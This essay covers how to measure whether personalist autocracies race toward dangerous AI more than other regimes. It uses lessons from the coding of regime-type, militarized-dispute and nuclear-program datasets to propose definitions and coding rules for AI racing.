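# How to measure racing toward dangerous AI when comparing political regimes

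## The question and the terms it needs

Political scientists have long asked whether a country's form of government affects how it behaves toward other countries. Some of their results concern dictatorships in which a single leader holds power without an effective check from party or army. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2014) takes it as established that such leaders start more wars, and *Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks 2014) found them substantially more likely than other regimes to pursue nuclear weapons. Do they also race harder toward dangerous AI, meaning that they speed up its development because of a rival and accept more risk than they would without that rival?

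The methods used to study war and nuclear weapons start from a record of which states entered which disputes, or of the year each weapons program began. Researchers argue over the entries, but the records exist. There is no agreed list of who raced on AI and when, so nobody can yet use these methods to answer the question.

Such a record would be a table. In cross-national research, each row is usually a country-year, meaning one state in one calendar year, so France in 2024 and France in 2025 fill two rows. One column holds the dependent variable, the outcome the study tries to explain, which here is whether, or how much, the state raced that year. Another holds the regime type, the state's category of political system. Further columns hold other factors that might confuse the comparison, such as national income, since a poor state cannot race even if its ruler wants to. The analyst then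 looks for differences in the outcome between regime types among rows that are otherwise alike.

Researchers cannot observe racing directly. To measure it, they need indicators, which are observable things that stand in for the concept, such as a budget line or a cancelled safety test.

### Democracies and two kinds of autocracy

In a democracy, voters can remove the government through competitive elections, and a government that loses leaves office. In July 1945, for example, Winston Churchill lost Britain's general election while the war against Japan was still under way, and he resigned.

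A personalist autocracy is a non-democracy in which one leader controls appointments, security forces and policy, and neither the party nor the army can effectively check him. Iraq under Saddam Hussein is a standard example. Saddam used his control of the intelligence services to find dissenters inside the regime, and he filled high offices with relatives and loyal associates who could expect to lose their positions if he lost power.

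In an institutionalized autocracy, the public has no more say than in other autocracies, but a party, junta or ruling family can constrain the leader or remove him. The Soviet Union after Stalin worked this way. In 1964 senior party figures removed Nikita Khrushchev after securing the support of the secret police and majorities in the party's leading bodies. Khrushchev had no police force of his own to detect the plot. Nearly all the other top officials kept their posts.

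*The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) uses the same three categories to study economic growth. Splitting autocracies into two groups can change what a study finds. Way and Weeks argue that earlier studies found little or no effect of regime type on nuclear decisions because they compared democracies with all nondemocracies, which puts Saddam Hussein's regime in the same group as one run by a Politburo.

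The theory behind the split is mostly about constraints on the leader. Blattman and colleagues collect the usual arguments that an unchecked ruler personally loses less from a war and may keep more of the gains, and that subordinates who fear him tell him what he wants to hear. If something like this also drives behaviour in AI, the regime label has to record whether anyone can stop the leader, not just whether the country holds elections.

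### Who assigns the labels

Most researchers take regime labels from an existing dataset, and the datasets differ in what they record. Geddes and colleagues' dataset covers 280 autocratic regimes in countries with more than a million people from 1946 to 2010, a total of 4,587 country-years.

They first determine whether a country is an autocracy. It is one if the executive took power other than through reasonably fair, competitive elections in which at least a tenth of the population could vote (with allowances for indirect elections and constitutional succession). It also becomes one if an elected government changes the rules to limit competition, or if the military keeps popular parties off the ballot or dictates policy in important areas.

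They then ask who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security apparatus. If a ruling party, a royal family or the military as an institution has control, the regime is dominant-party, monarchic or military, respectively. If a narrower group around one dictator has control, the regime is personalist. Merging the dominant-party, monarchic and military labels gives a workable but imperfect category of institutionalized autocracy. The dataset also contains hybrids, so a researcher has to decide and record where to put a regime that is partly party-based and partly personalist.

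Geddes and colleagues ask their coders only for facts, such as who controls the security apparatus or whether the dictator has had other officers killed or jailed, and decide themselves what those facts mean.

One drawback is that each regime keeps a single label for as long as it lasts. The political scientist Milan Svolik objected that this makes it very hard to say when a party dictatorship has turned into a personalist one. In *Personalism in Dictatorships*, Escribà-Folch and Timoneda side with scholars who prefer to treat personalism as a matter of degree, present to some extent in every autocracy and changing from year to year. They use a later index by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, which is based on eight questions about each year of a dictator's rule.

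| Control over party and civilian offices | Control over the armed forces |
|---|---|
| Does access to office depend on personal loyalty to the leader? | Does the leader personally control the security apparatus? |
| Did he create a new support party after taking power? | Does he promote loyal officers or force others to retire? |
| Does he control appointments to the party's executive committee? | Has he created paramilitary units or a guard loyal to himself? |
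| Is that committee absent, or a rubber stamp? | Does he imprison or kill officers without a fair trial? |

A statistical model turns the answers into a score between 0 and 1. On average, the score rises quickly in a leader's first years and more slowly after about twenty years, so a fixed label will be wrong for part of many long reigns. This is a current concern for AI because Blattman and colleagues say the leaders of both Russia and China have dismantled institutional checks in recent years.

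The other main source is V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project that asks country experts to score several hundred features of political systems. Typically five or more experts rate each feature, and the project publishes uncertainty ranges for its estimates. Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg (2018), in *Regimes of the World (RoW)*, used fixed thresholds on these scores to sort states into four categories. A state counts as a democracy only if it scores above 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 for multiparty elections, above 2 on a similar scale for free and fair elections, and above 0.5 on an index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1. Democracies that also meet thresholds for access to justice, transparent law enforcement and limits on government are liberal democracies, and the others are electoral democracies. An autocracy is electoral if it holds at least nominally multiparty elections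 for the executive and the legislature, and closed if it does not. Lührmann and colleagues also mark cases close to a threshold, so that an analyst can check whether a result still holds without them.

By this scheme, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies in the world at the end of 2025. Democracy Without Borders reported that 57 of the autocracies were electoral and 35 were closed. These figures don't show how many were personalist, because a ruler can hold multiparty elections and have no party able to remove him, and a closed one-party state can have a Politburo that removes leaders.

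V-Dem's categories distinguish democracies from autocracies up to the present, but the dataset that identifies personalist regimes stops in 2010, before most of the AI activity a study would code. Blattman and colleagues note that data on autocracy and personalism together are generally available only from 1960 to 2010. A study of AI will probably have to code personalism afresh for recent years, and the eight questions are a sensible place to start. It may also need to measure personalism in democracies. *How Personalist Politics Is Changing Democracies* (2021) introduced a yearly index of personalism within democracies for 1991 to 2020 and found that it had risen, so a study that treats all democratic leaders as equally constrained is making an assumption.

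The choice of dataset can change a study's result. Blattman and colleagues ran one growth regression with eight published codings of autocracy. With five of them, they found a statistically significant loss of income, between 0.5 and 0.8 percent, in the first year after a move to autocracy. With the other three, including the coding by Geddes and colleagues, they found no significant loss. They attribute the disagreement mainly to differences in the datasets' country coverage and coding rules. Lührmann and colleagues found that their own labels differed from those of existing datasets in 7 to 12 percent of country-years. A study of AI might have only a dozen states capable of racing, so a single disputed label could change its result more easily than in a dataset with thousands of rows.

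The date on which a dataset records the regime can also matter. Geddes and colleagues record the regime in place on January 1 and V-Dem records it on December 31, so their labels for the same year describe moments almost twelve months apart. For a slow-moving outcome like national income, this is a minor problem that a researcher can fix by shifting one column. AI changes a great deal in twelve months, and a researcher who overlooks the difference could credit a burst of development to a regime that came to power after it.

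### From a concept to a score

The outcome column also needs a source, and no ready-made dataset exists for it. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, divide the path from an idea to a number into four levels. The background concept is the full range of meanings that people attach to a word. The systematized concept is the one meaning that a researcher picks and defines. Indicators are the procedures for scoring cases against that definition, and scores are the results. Researchers can also work backwards, because odd scores may show that the indicator or the definition needs revising.

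Suppose a town council wants to know whether its buses are good. "Good" is a background concept and could mean cheap, frequent or clean. The council chooses punctuality and defines it as reaching each stop within five minutes of the timetable. This definition is its systematized concept. Its indicator is the depot's log of departures, which gives a score of 96 percent on time.

A measure is reliable if two people who follow the same procedure get the same answer, and valid if its score captures the concept. The council's measure is reliable, since any two clerks who read the log will arrive at 96, but it isn't valid, because the buses leave the depot on time and then sit in traffic. The council could instead ask passengers whether their bus came "more or less on time". That would be closer to the concept but less reliable, because passengers will disagree about what "more or less" allows.

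Regime datasets involve the same trade-off. Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland, who compiled a rival to the Geddes dataset, class a dictatorship as military if the dictator wears or ever wore a uniform. Coders will seldom disagree about that, but the rule groups a strongman who has jailed his rivals in the officer corps with a junta chairman whose fellow officers can dismiss him. Anyone who studies constraints on leaders needs to distinguish the two. Geddes and colleagues therefore accept more complicated rules, while granting that simple ones are easier to replicate.

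Adcock and Collier also distinguish two complaints that sound alike. Suppose an index gives Mexico 5 out of 10 for democracy in the years before 2000, when its long-dominant party first lost the presidency. One critic may say that the score is wrong under the index's own definition. Another may say that the definition leaves out something essential to democracy, such as social equality. Better evidence about Mexico could settle the first complaint but not the second. Any coding of AI racing will meet both. Someone who objects that a state "wasn't really racing" may be disputing the facts or the definition, and it helps to find out which before replying.

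Random error in the scores, where repeated coding gives inconsistent answers, mostly makes real differences between regimes harder to see. Systematic error, or bias, pushes scores in one direction, and if it affects one regime type more than another, it can create a difference that does not exist. This can easily happen because an indicator that is valid in one setting may be invalid in another. For example, a count of press reports about postponed AI releases might work well enough in a country with a free press but would miss most postponements in a country without one. Democracies would then look more cautious simply because their caution is easier to find.

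### Why AI is harder to code than war

Wars are easier to code in a dataset than AI races. Troops cross a border on a particular date, on somebody's order, and the other side usually says so. AI development is gradual, so no one day separates a state that is racing from one that is merely investing. Companies do most of the work, and it is often unclear how far a company's act is also an act of its government. Some of the work is secret. No single decision is comparable to an attack, because a government can take part in a race by funding what its firms already do, or just by declining to slow them down.

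It is safer to begin with a definition of racing that is strict enough to exclude ordinary commercial competition, because starting from the data that are easiest to download can reduce racing to whatever those data count. The next step is to choose the units, meaning whose behaviour counts and which states to compare. After that come the indicators and a rule for combining them into one score. The last step is to test for bias by checking whether errors in the record could by themselves produce a difference between regimes.

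## How coding choices shaped regime findings on war and nuclear weapons

Researchers on war and nuclear weapons went through these steps decades ago, and others have since checked their records case by case. Many of the resulting disputes are about decisions that must have seemed clerical at the time, such as whether seizing a fishing boat counts as an act of aggression or what year a secret program began. Findings about regime type also depend on these decisions.

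### What counts as a dispute

Wars are rare, so researchers who need enough cases for statistics usually study a wider class of events called militarized interstate disputes. In a dispute, one state threatens, displays or uses military force explicitly against another state's government, officials, forces, property or territory. The act must be deliberate, overt and approved by the acting state's government, so a border guard's accidental shot across the frontier doesn't count.

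The Correlates of War project, an academic group that maintains the data, assembles each dispute from incidents, which are single acts such as an alert, a blockade or a raid. Its coders join incidents into one dispute if they involve the same states and the same issue, and they treat the dispute as over once six months pass without a new incident. Suppose a state puts its army on alert in March, moves a brigade to the border in April and shells a border post in June. The coders record three incidents and one dispute. If the shelling comes in December instead, they record two disputes, and a researcher who counts disputes will find twice as much aggression in nearly the same behaviour. The records begin in 1816, and Palmer, McManus and colleagues extended them to 2014 in *The MID5 Dataset, 2011–2014*.

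Jessica Weeks used this dataset to compare autocracies with one another in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012). Each row recorded whether one state initiated a dispute against another in a given year, so Iraq's conduct toward Iran in 1980 and Iran's toward Iraq filled separate rows. She divided autocracies by how far regime insiders could hold the leader to account and by whether civilians or soldiers were in charge. Civilian regimes with powerful insiders were no more belligerent overall than democracies, but personalist regimes and military juntas started more disputes.

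In these data, the initiator of a dispute is the state that takes the first militarized action, which may not be the state that caused the quarrel. If a coastguard seizes a foreign trawler for fishing illegally, the coastguard's government can count as the initiator, even if the trawler's captain knew he was in that country's waters.

### Disputes that depend on a protest

Gibler and Little (2016), in *Heterogeneity in the Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs), 1816–2001*, found that coders had used two tests for including a case in the dispute data. Under the familiar test, a case counts if a state takes military action against another state. Under the other, a case counts if a state acts against private citizens of another country, often the crew of a fishing boat, and those citizens' government protests. Gibler notes in *MID Data* that the protesting government took no military action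 in these cases.

Suppose a dataset counts the seizure of a fishing boat as a dispute only if the boat's government protests. Two navies each seize ten foreign trawlers. The first takes them from a neighbour whose fishers have influence in parliament and whose government protests every time. The second takes them from a neighbour whose government ignores its fishers. The dataset would record ten disputes for the first navy's government and none for the second's, although the navies behaved identically. If democracies protest more readily on behalf of their citizens, states that seize boats from democracies will look more aggressive. Many of those states are themselves democracies, so the data would understate how peacefully democracies treat each other.

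Gibler and Little's results fit this pattern. They found that the cases that depend on a protest have different causes from the rest, and that omitting them makes the estimated effects of most predictors of conflict more accurate. Some earlier researchers tried to avoid trivial cases by keeping only disputes in which someone died, but Gibler and Little found that this substantially underestimates how peaceful similar regimes are toward each other. They published a list of the protest cases so that other researchers can run analyses with and without them.

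Gibler also counts 84 disputes, almost 4 percent of the total, that are attacks on shipping in the Tanker War between Iran and Iraq from 1984 to 1988. Another 40 consist of a single incident in which a state declared war during one of the world wars. A simple count gives each tanker attack the same weight as the Cuban missile crisis, and it treats the 84 disputes as separate observations even though they come from two governments fighting one long war.

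In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser found a more basic mismatch between the data and the question. According to a well-known theory, democracies make more believable threats because an elected leader who backs down from a public threat will suffer for it at home. Earlier researchers had tested this with general datasets of disputes and crises. They often counted a threat as successful if the target of the dispute didn't respond with force.

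Downes and Sechser re-examined the cases and found few threats of any kind, and few successful ones by democracies. A dispute can occur without a demand. If a navy seizes a trawler and the owner's government only sends a diplomatic note, the case fits the coding for a successful threat even though no one made a threat. In a dataset built to record coercive threats, Downes and Sechser found that democracies were no more successful than other states. The original coders had recorded these cases correctly, but later researchers used a variable that didn't measure whether threats succeeded.

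### The audit of the dispute data

In a much larger check, *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data*, Gibler, Miller and Little compared the dispute dataset with the project's coding rules and proposed changes to more than 72 percent of it. They recommended removing 373 disputes, almost 15 percent. Some of these contain no incident that meets the definition, and others duplicate part of another dispute between the same states over the same issue. For 19, they could find no supporting source.

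They also reran published studies on the corrected data and reported that several reached substantively different conclusions. The project's team replied in Palmer, D'Orazio and colleagues (2020), *Updating the Militarized Interstate Dispute Data*, and accepted about 76 percent of the recommended removals and mergers. But the team attributed some of the overturned findings to how the critics had rerun the studies, and considered the differences that did come from the data uncommon and modest.

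In *Replication Data for: The Importance of Correct Measurement*, the critics replied that the project's team had reviewed only a minority of their changes and had left more than ten thousand altered values unexamined. They returned to the replications and again found large differences. In *The Militarized Interstate Dispute Dataset*, the team maintained that the recommended changes had made little difference to the core findings of two published studies. Gibler and Miller (2024), in *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation Dataset, 1816-2014*, have since released a full replacement, which they say corrects thousands of errors and fills in every missing estimate of deaths, so researchers on war now have to choose between rival datasets covering the same two centuries.

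Both sides agree that a dataset in use since the early 1980s contained many entries that violated its coding rules. They disagree about how much these errors matter, which can vary by study. Researchers who assign dates to nuclear weapons programs have less room for error because they have only a couple of dozen cases.

### Dating a nuclear weapons program

Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, use two rules to decide when a program began. Under the first, which applies to the five declared nuclear states (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China), a program starts in the year the country's highest decision maker authorized it. Prime Minister Pierre Mendès-France authorized France's program on December 26, 1954, so its start year is 1954, but it would have been 1955 if he had authorized the program a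 week later.

Jo and Gartzke say there is little clear information about the decisions of other states because their programs are usually secret. They therefore use a second rule, which dates the start of a suspect state's program to the year its nuclear activity rises noticeably. This activity includes building or buying reactors, except small ones for basic research, and building plants to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. For every state, they date the end of the program to the year the highest decision maker stops it.

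A difficulty with the second rule is that a country may want reactors for electricity. Jo and Gartzke date Iran's program from 1974, when the Shah's government set up an atomic energy organization and signed a ten-year fuel contract with the United States. They date Iraq's program from 1973, when Iraq began negotiating to buy French reactors. Both governments may have wanted weapons, but a country that wanted only electricity could have done the same things.

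Coders also risk dating a program from when someone first noticed it. Jo and Gartzke think North Korea probably began a concerted effort between 1980 and 1982. They chose 1982 because South Korean intelligence first reported construction at the Yongbyon nuclear site that year.

Sonali Singh and Christopher Way compiled a separate list for *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004) and later updated it. They code a state as exploring nuclear weapons if its leaders authorize a study of the nuclear option or link research to the defence agencies that would run a weapons program. They code it as pursuing nuclear weapons if it makes an explicit effort to acquire them. The table below covers years of pursuit before a first weapon, for states on which the lists differ. Singh and Way's dates come from an appendix by Way and Weeks, and the others come from Jo and Gartzke's codebook.

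| State | Singh and Way (updated) | Jo and Gartzke |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 1974–1978 | 1971–1978 |
| Iran | from 1985 | 1974–1978, then from 1984 |
| Iraq | 1982–1995 | 1973–2002 |
| North Korea | 1980–2005 | from 1982 |
| India | 1964–1987 | 1964–1965, 1972–1987 |
| Egypt | 1965–1974 | no program |
| Libya | 1970–2003 | no program |
| Australia | 1961–1973 | no program |
| Sweden | exploration only | 1946–1969 |
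| Yugoslavia | exploration only | 1953–1963, 1982–1987 |
| Romania | exploration only | 1981–1989 |

The notes on South Africa show how careful coders can pick different years from the same history. In 1971 the minister of mines allowed the country's Atomic Energy Board to investigate nuclear explosives. In 1974 the prime minister, John Vorster, told the board to develop the ability to build them. Jo and Gartzke report both events and choose 1971. If they had applied their rule for declared states, which is to look for a decision at the very top, they would have chosen 1974, as Singh and Way do.

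This disagreement hardly affects a comparison of regimes, because South Africa had the same political system in both years. The choice of start date matters more for Iran, because a 1974 start counts against the Shah's monarchy and a 1985 start counts against the Islamic Republic.

Jo and Gartzke leave out Egypt because its ambitions never became an actual program, as it failed to obtain the large reactors it needed to produce plutonium. That is reasonable for studying which states came close to a bomb, but someone studying which leaders were willing to seek one would want to include Egypt. Dropping states because they failed early makes their regimes look more restrained than they were.

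Jo and Gartzke leave a gap in India's program between 1965 and 1972 because they count only work the government had authorized. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi cancelled the first nuclear explosives project in 1966, but a group of government scientists continued the work without approval until 1971. Singh and Way's dates include those years.

Clerical slips add to these differences. The heading of Jo and Gartzke's note on Yugoslavia gives 1948 as the first year, but the note and their summary table give 1953. Way and Weeks's appendix also reprints Jo and Gartzke's dates with errors. It lists no program for Argentina, although the codebook gives one from 1976 to 1990. It shortens Taiwan's ten years to one and omits the gaps for India and Iran.

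### Iraq after 1991

Jo and Gartzke code Iraq as pursuing nuclear weapons for thirty years, until 2002. But the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, reported in 2004 that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear program in 1991, after the Gulf War. The group found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart the program.

Under Jo and Gartzke's own rule, a program ends when the leader stops it. If the Survey Group was right, the last Iraqi year should be 1991, and eleven of the thirty years coded for Iraq are wrong. Singh and Way's updated dates, which end in 1995, would still end four years too late. Jo and Gartzke's codebook appeared two years after the Survey Group's report, but its note on Iraq covers only the start of the program.

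The group also concluded that Saddam hoped to rebuild his weapons capability once international sanctions ended. That hope could justify a later end date in a measure of what leaders want, but not in Jo and Gartzke's column, which records only programs.

Many governments wrongly believed in 2002 that Saddam was still seeking a bomb, partly because of the kind of ruler he was. If coders are also quicker to believe in a hidden program when the suspect is a dictator, they will add years of pursuit to the regimes that the theory expects to pursue weapons, and the data will seem to confirm the theory. Iraq alone can't show that coders do this in general, but one case can affect the results a good deal when the list is this short.

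### Starting a program and continuing one

Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan warned in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (2009) that differences between the lists could affect results. Way and Weeks responded in a January 2012 draft by running their analyses on both lists. Their outcome is ongoing pursuit, which counts every year in which a state had a program but no weapon. A state that acquires a weapon leaves the dataset. The alternative, onset, counts only the year the program began.

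For the years up to 1999, they measure personalism with eight questions from Barbara Geddes's earlier research, and for later years they use another scholar's update. They code Mao's China and Stalin's Soviet Union as personalist, although Geddes's own typology classifies both as party regimes. They don't code Iran as personalist, even under Ayatollah Khomeini, though they acknowledge that many scholars would.

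Researchers also had to decide what to hold constant. Earlier studies of proliferation often controlled for how many disputes a state was involved in, as a sign of how threatened it was. But personalist regimes get into more disputes. If those disputes are part of the reason a dictator wants nuclear weapons, controlling for disputes removes some of the effect of regime type.

Way and Weeks compare controlling for disputes to estimating the effect of education on earnings while holding occupation constant, when many people get into their occupations through education. They control for the number of land borders instead, because a dictator doesn't usually change it. The result held when they added disputes back as a check.

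The table gives the draft's main results. The hazard ratio is the yearly risk that a personalist regime starts a program, divided by the same risk for other regimes. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if regime type had no effect.

| Way and Weeks, draft of January 2012 | Singh and Way dates | Jo and Gartzke dates |
|---|---|---|
| Personalist regime-years spent in pursuit | 7 percent | 5.4 percent |
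| Other regime-years spent in pursuit | 2.1 percent | 2.7 percent |
| Program starts | 17 | 15 |
| Hazard ratio for starting, four models | 2.49 to 3.04 | 2.39 to 3.20 |
| p-value for starting, four models | .023 to .071 | .040 to .089 |

With Singh and Way's dates, the share of years spent pursuing nuclear weapons was more than three times as large for personalist regimes as for other regimes. With Jo and Gartzke's, it was exactly twice as large. Disagreements over individual countries probably explain part of the difference. Singh and Way count 34 years of pursuit by Libya, which was a personalist regime for nearly all that time, while Jo and Gartzke count none. Only Jo and Gartzke count democratic Sweden, with 24 years of pursuit.

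Another weakness of both comparisons is that slow programs count for more than fast ones. By Singh and Way's dates, France pursued the bomb for six years before getting it, while Libya pursued it for 34 years without success. Each government decided to start only once, but Libya supplies almost six times as many rows of pursuit because France left the dataset when it got its bomb in 1960. If personalist regimes are bad at running complicated technical projects, they will accumulate more years of pursuit even if they start programs no more often than other regimes.

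Counting every year of ongoing pursuit also holds a government responsible for a program it inherited. Argentina's military junta began the country's program in the 1970s. Raúl Alfonsín, the elected president who took over in December 1983, cut the atomic energy commission's budget by 40 percent in 1984 and began a nuclear reconciliation with Brazil. Singh and Way, like Jo and Gartzke, nevertheless code Argentina as pursuing weapons until 1990, so Alfonsín's government gets the same score as the junta on a measure of ongoing pursuit.

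Way and Weeks acknowledge the problem of slow programs and expect personalist regimes to be inefficient at building weapons. Their main models include the number of years since a state last pursued weapons, so that they don't treat each year as a wholly fresh decision. That helps, but the single estimate for personalism still mixes the chance of starting a program with the chance of continuing one.

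They offer three further answers. One is to count the years in which states possessed nuclear weapons as well as the years of pursuit, which adds many years for non-personalist regimes that had succeeded in getting weapons. The link with personalism remains strong, but the outcome is now having or seeking weapons rather than deciding to seek them.

They also remove North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya from the data, one at a time. The result survives each removal, though removing Iraq weakens it most with both sets of dates. With Singh and Way's dates, removing Iraq lowers the odds that a personalist regime is pursuing weapons from about eleven times those of other regimes to about eight times. But removing one state at a time can't show whether the result would survive without all four, and the doubt was about the combined weight of such long programs.

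In another check, Way and Weeks add national income per head to the model. The estimated odds ratio falls from about eleven to about five with Singh and Way's dates, and from about 26 to about six with Jo and Gartzke's. Way and Weeks attribute almost all of this drop to missing income data, which removes the years after 2000, rather than to income itself. Those years include the end of Libya's nuclear program and the continued pursuit of nuclear weapons by North Korea and Iran. This suggests that the estimated size of the effect depends heavily on a few years in a few countries.

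Their best answer is to study onset directly, with a model that compares, in each year, the states that started a program for the first time with those that had still never started one. A state leaves the data once it starts, so how long its program then takes doesn't affect the result. Personalist regimes still look more likely to start a program, by a factor of about two and a half to three.

The evidence is much weaker, though, because it rests on 17 or 15 events. All eight p-values are below .10, but only four are below the customary .05. For the basic model with Singh and Way's dates, the reported standard error implies a 95 percent interval from about 0.9 to 6.7, so personalist regimes might be anywhere from slightly less likely than others to start a program to more than six times as likely. Recoding a single case could move these estimates noticeably. China's start in the 1950s, for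 example, counts as personalist only because Way and Weeks's index classes Mao's rule that way.

These are all draft figures, and anyone who quotes them should say so. Way and Weeks reach the same main conclusion in their published 2014 article, where they also say the finding is robust to different program dates. The draft evidence supports the conclusion that personalist regimes spent a larger share of their years pursuing nuclear weapons. It gives decent but much less secure support to the claim that these regimes were more likely to start pursuing them.

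### Rules for coding AI

A dataset on AI will resemble the nuclear lists more than the dispute data, since it will include few states and governments will keep some of the evidence secret. Jo and Gartzke's most useful practice, and an easy one to copy, was to write a short note on each country with the sources for the dates they chose. These notes let readers find the problems in the coding of Iraq or South Africa. Anyone coding AI data should write a note for every entry, and also for each state with no entry, explaining why it has none.

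Coders should apply the same test to every state, however open or secretive it is. They can do this by recording two dates, one for the decision and one for the first public evidence of it. If a government secretly orders a crash program in 2025 and a newspaper reveals it in 2027, the coder records both years. Researchers can then see how long such decisions usually stay hidden under each type of regime, and can avoid assuming that a secretive state has made none in the most recent years. If only the second date is known, the first should stay blank, because a guess would hide the fact that it is unknown.

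An event shouldn't enter the data only because somebody complained about it, since countries that allow public protest would then supply most of the events. A complaint can still prompt the coder to look for evidence of the same act in budgets, procurement notices or technical reports.

The coder also has to decide in advance how to group acts into episodes, as the dispute coders do with their six-month rule, because a government that announces one funding program in ten speeches has made only one decision. No particular gap naturally separates two episodes, and six months may be too long for AI, so it makes sense to record each act separately and let other researchers group them differently.

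Starting, continuing and stopping a race need separate columns in the dataset, along with a note of which government made the original decision. Otherwise, a new government that inherits a race and slows it down, as Alfonsín's did with Argentina's nuclear program, would look the same as the government that began it. Restarts need a column too. Way and Weeks's onset model drops a country after its first start, so a similar analysis of AI would miss the restart if a state paused its program and then rushed ahead again.

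The data should include failed attempts, because a leader who orders a dangerous program but can't get the chips has shown the same willingness as one who can. Cases with weak evidence should get a separate, lower grade, like Singh and Way's "exploration", so that researchers can include the doubtful cases or leave them out. Buying computing power doesn't prove racing, just as buying a reactor doesn't prove an interest in bombs, so without other evidence it should get that lower grade at most.

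The coder should revisit old entries when better evidence appears, and keep the earlier versions and a log of changes. Before publishing a difference between regimes, a researcher should rerun the analysis with a second coder's dates, and then without the most influential states, removing them first one at a time and then together. If two or three countries account for most of the racing years, as a few long programs did for nuclear weapons, readers need to know which ones.

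## Deciding what counts as racing toward dangerous AI

The two lists of nuclear programs disagree partly because their compilers defined pursuit differently. "Racing" is a looser word than "pursuit", so coders will disagree even more about AI unless they have a written definition before they look at any country.

A state is racing if it speeds up its development of dangerous AI, does so because of a rival state, and accepts extra risk because of that rival. A state that meets only the first two conditions is competing hard, and coders should give it a separate code so that researchers can see how much a result depends on the risk condition.

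### Evidence for each attribute

"Faster" has to mean faster than development would otherwise have gone. If a ministry's AI budget was already due to double, the doubling is not a speed-up, even though spending rose from the year before. Decisions that change a schedule, such as an earlier deadline for a national AI model or an emergency grant, are better evidence. A government can also speed up development by dropping restrictions, such as a planned limit on large training runs.

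For the second attribute, the coder needs to know why the government acted. Sometimes a published rule gives the answer, though few governments are so explicit. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) mentions one such rule, Britain's policy before the First World War of keeping a fleet as large as the next two navies combined.

A state can also race against a rival that isn't really racing. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes how fear of a German atomic bomb drove the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb program. It quotes Albert Einstein as saying later that, had he known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". The German threat was much smaller than the Americans feared, but the fear still gave them a reason to hurry.

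The third attribute is harder to establish. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. The team found this very unlikely, though Emery-Xu and colleagues say that Teller and others kept worrying until the first test. We can't know whether the United States would have waited longer if Germany had had no physicists. The project continued after Germany surrendered, two months before the test, so Germany can't have been the only reason to continue by then, but the war with Japan was still going on.

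In a case like this, the coder can see what the government did but not what it would have done without the rival, and even the people in charge may not know. It also isn't obvious whether the comparison should assume that the rival is absent or that it is present and equally cautious.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares AI companies that compete freely with the same companies under a common rule. In its illustrative model, three competing companies take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule limiting how much computing power each may put into research lengthens this to 69 months and cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs that Gan took from someone else's scenario, not measurements.

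The companies in Gan's slower world still have rivals. Gan also tries to separate two causes of the extra risk: the contest to come first, and the fact that each company bears only part of the danger it creates. If Gan removes the contest first, over 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability disappears, but the contest accounts for only 65 percent of it when averaged over both orders of removal. So even when a modeller knows every number, the share of risk due to rivalry depends on how they calculate it.

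Grading the evidence that a state accepted extra risk is more realistic than estimating how much it accepted. A government's own earlier standard is usually the best available baseline. If a government drops an outside testing requirement it had last year, and meeting minutes give a rival's progress as the reason, the evidence is strong. A speech about winning is weak evidence because a government can give one without changing the risk it accepts.

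The third attribute is needed because speed and risk often go together but not always, and a coder who assumes that they always do will miss the exceptions. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives a reason to think that going faster is dangerous. When developers hurry, researchers spend less time with the systems at each level of capability, so they have made less progress on safety when the next level arrives. But the paper also uses a model by Joe Carlsmith in which AI is safe as long as its capability stays below the level its developer can handle. In this model, a state that hurries while well below that level adds little danger, and one that also raises the level as it hurries may add none.

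### Four hard cases

A government that bans the sale of advanced chips to a rival is acting because of that rival, but the ban doesn't speed up the government's own AI development, so it belongs in a separate column for slowing a rival. The ban could lead to more racing or less. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which two states are most tempted to cut corners when they are almost level, so a ban that widens the leader's advantage might make the leader more willing to pause. In another part of the same model, the leader pauses and the state behind it races to catch up. If the target of the ban responds by rushing out AI models with less testing, the target is the one racing.

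A government program that pays factories and hospitals to use AI counts as adoption, because it spreads systems that already exist. The extra sales will help AI companies pay for more powerful models, but tax cuts and good universities help them too, and a definition that includes every indirect benefit will include most economic policy. If one line of the program's budget pays for training a more capable model, the coder should enter that line separately and test it against all three attributes.

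A Gulf monarchy that buys many advanced chips may be making an ordinary investment, either to rent out computing power or to earn money from something other than oil. Späth argues in *The Great AI Game* (2026) that states other than the United States and China can get AI good enough for their strategic needs without building the most advanced models themselves. Without other evidence, the coder should give the purchase only the lower grade for weak cases. The coder should also find out who uses the chips. If an American company rents them to train its next model, they may speed up American development more than the monarchy's.

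The last case involves commercial competition. A company may speed up and take more risk because of a competitor, but that alone doesn't mean its government is racing. Suppose a leading company pauses training after an accident, and in the same month its country's president rejects any slowdown because a foreign rival would get ahead. The company has shown restraint. The president's refusal counts as racing if there is evidence that he would have accepted a limit without the rival, for example if he had backed a safety bill and dropped it when the rival released a new model. If he opposes all regulation of business, he would probably have refused anyway. The coder should record the company and the president separately, because in a single entry their actions would cancel out and the state would appear to have done nothing.

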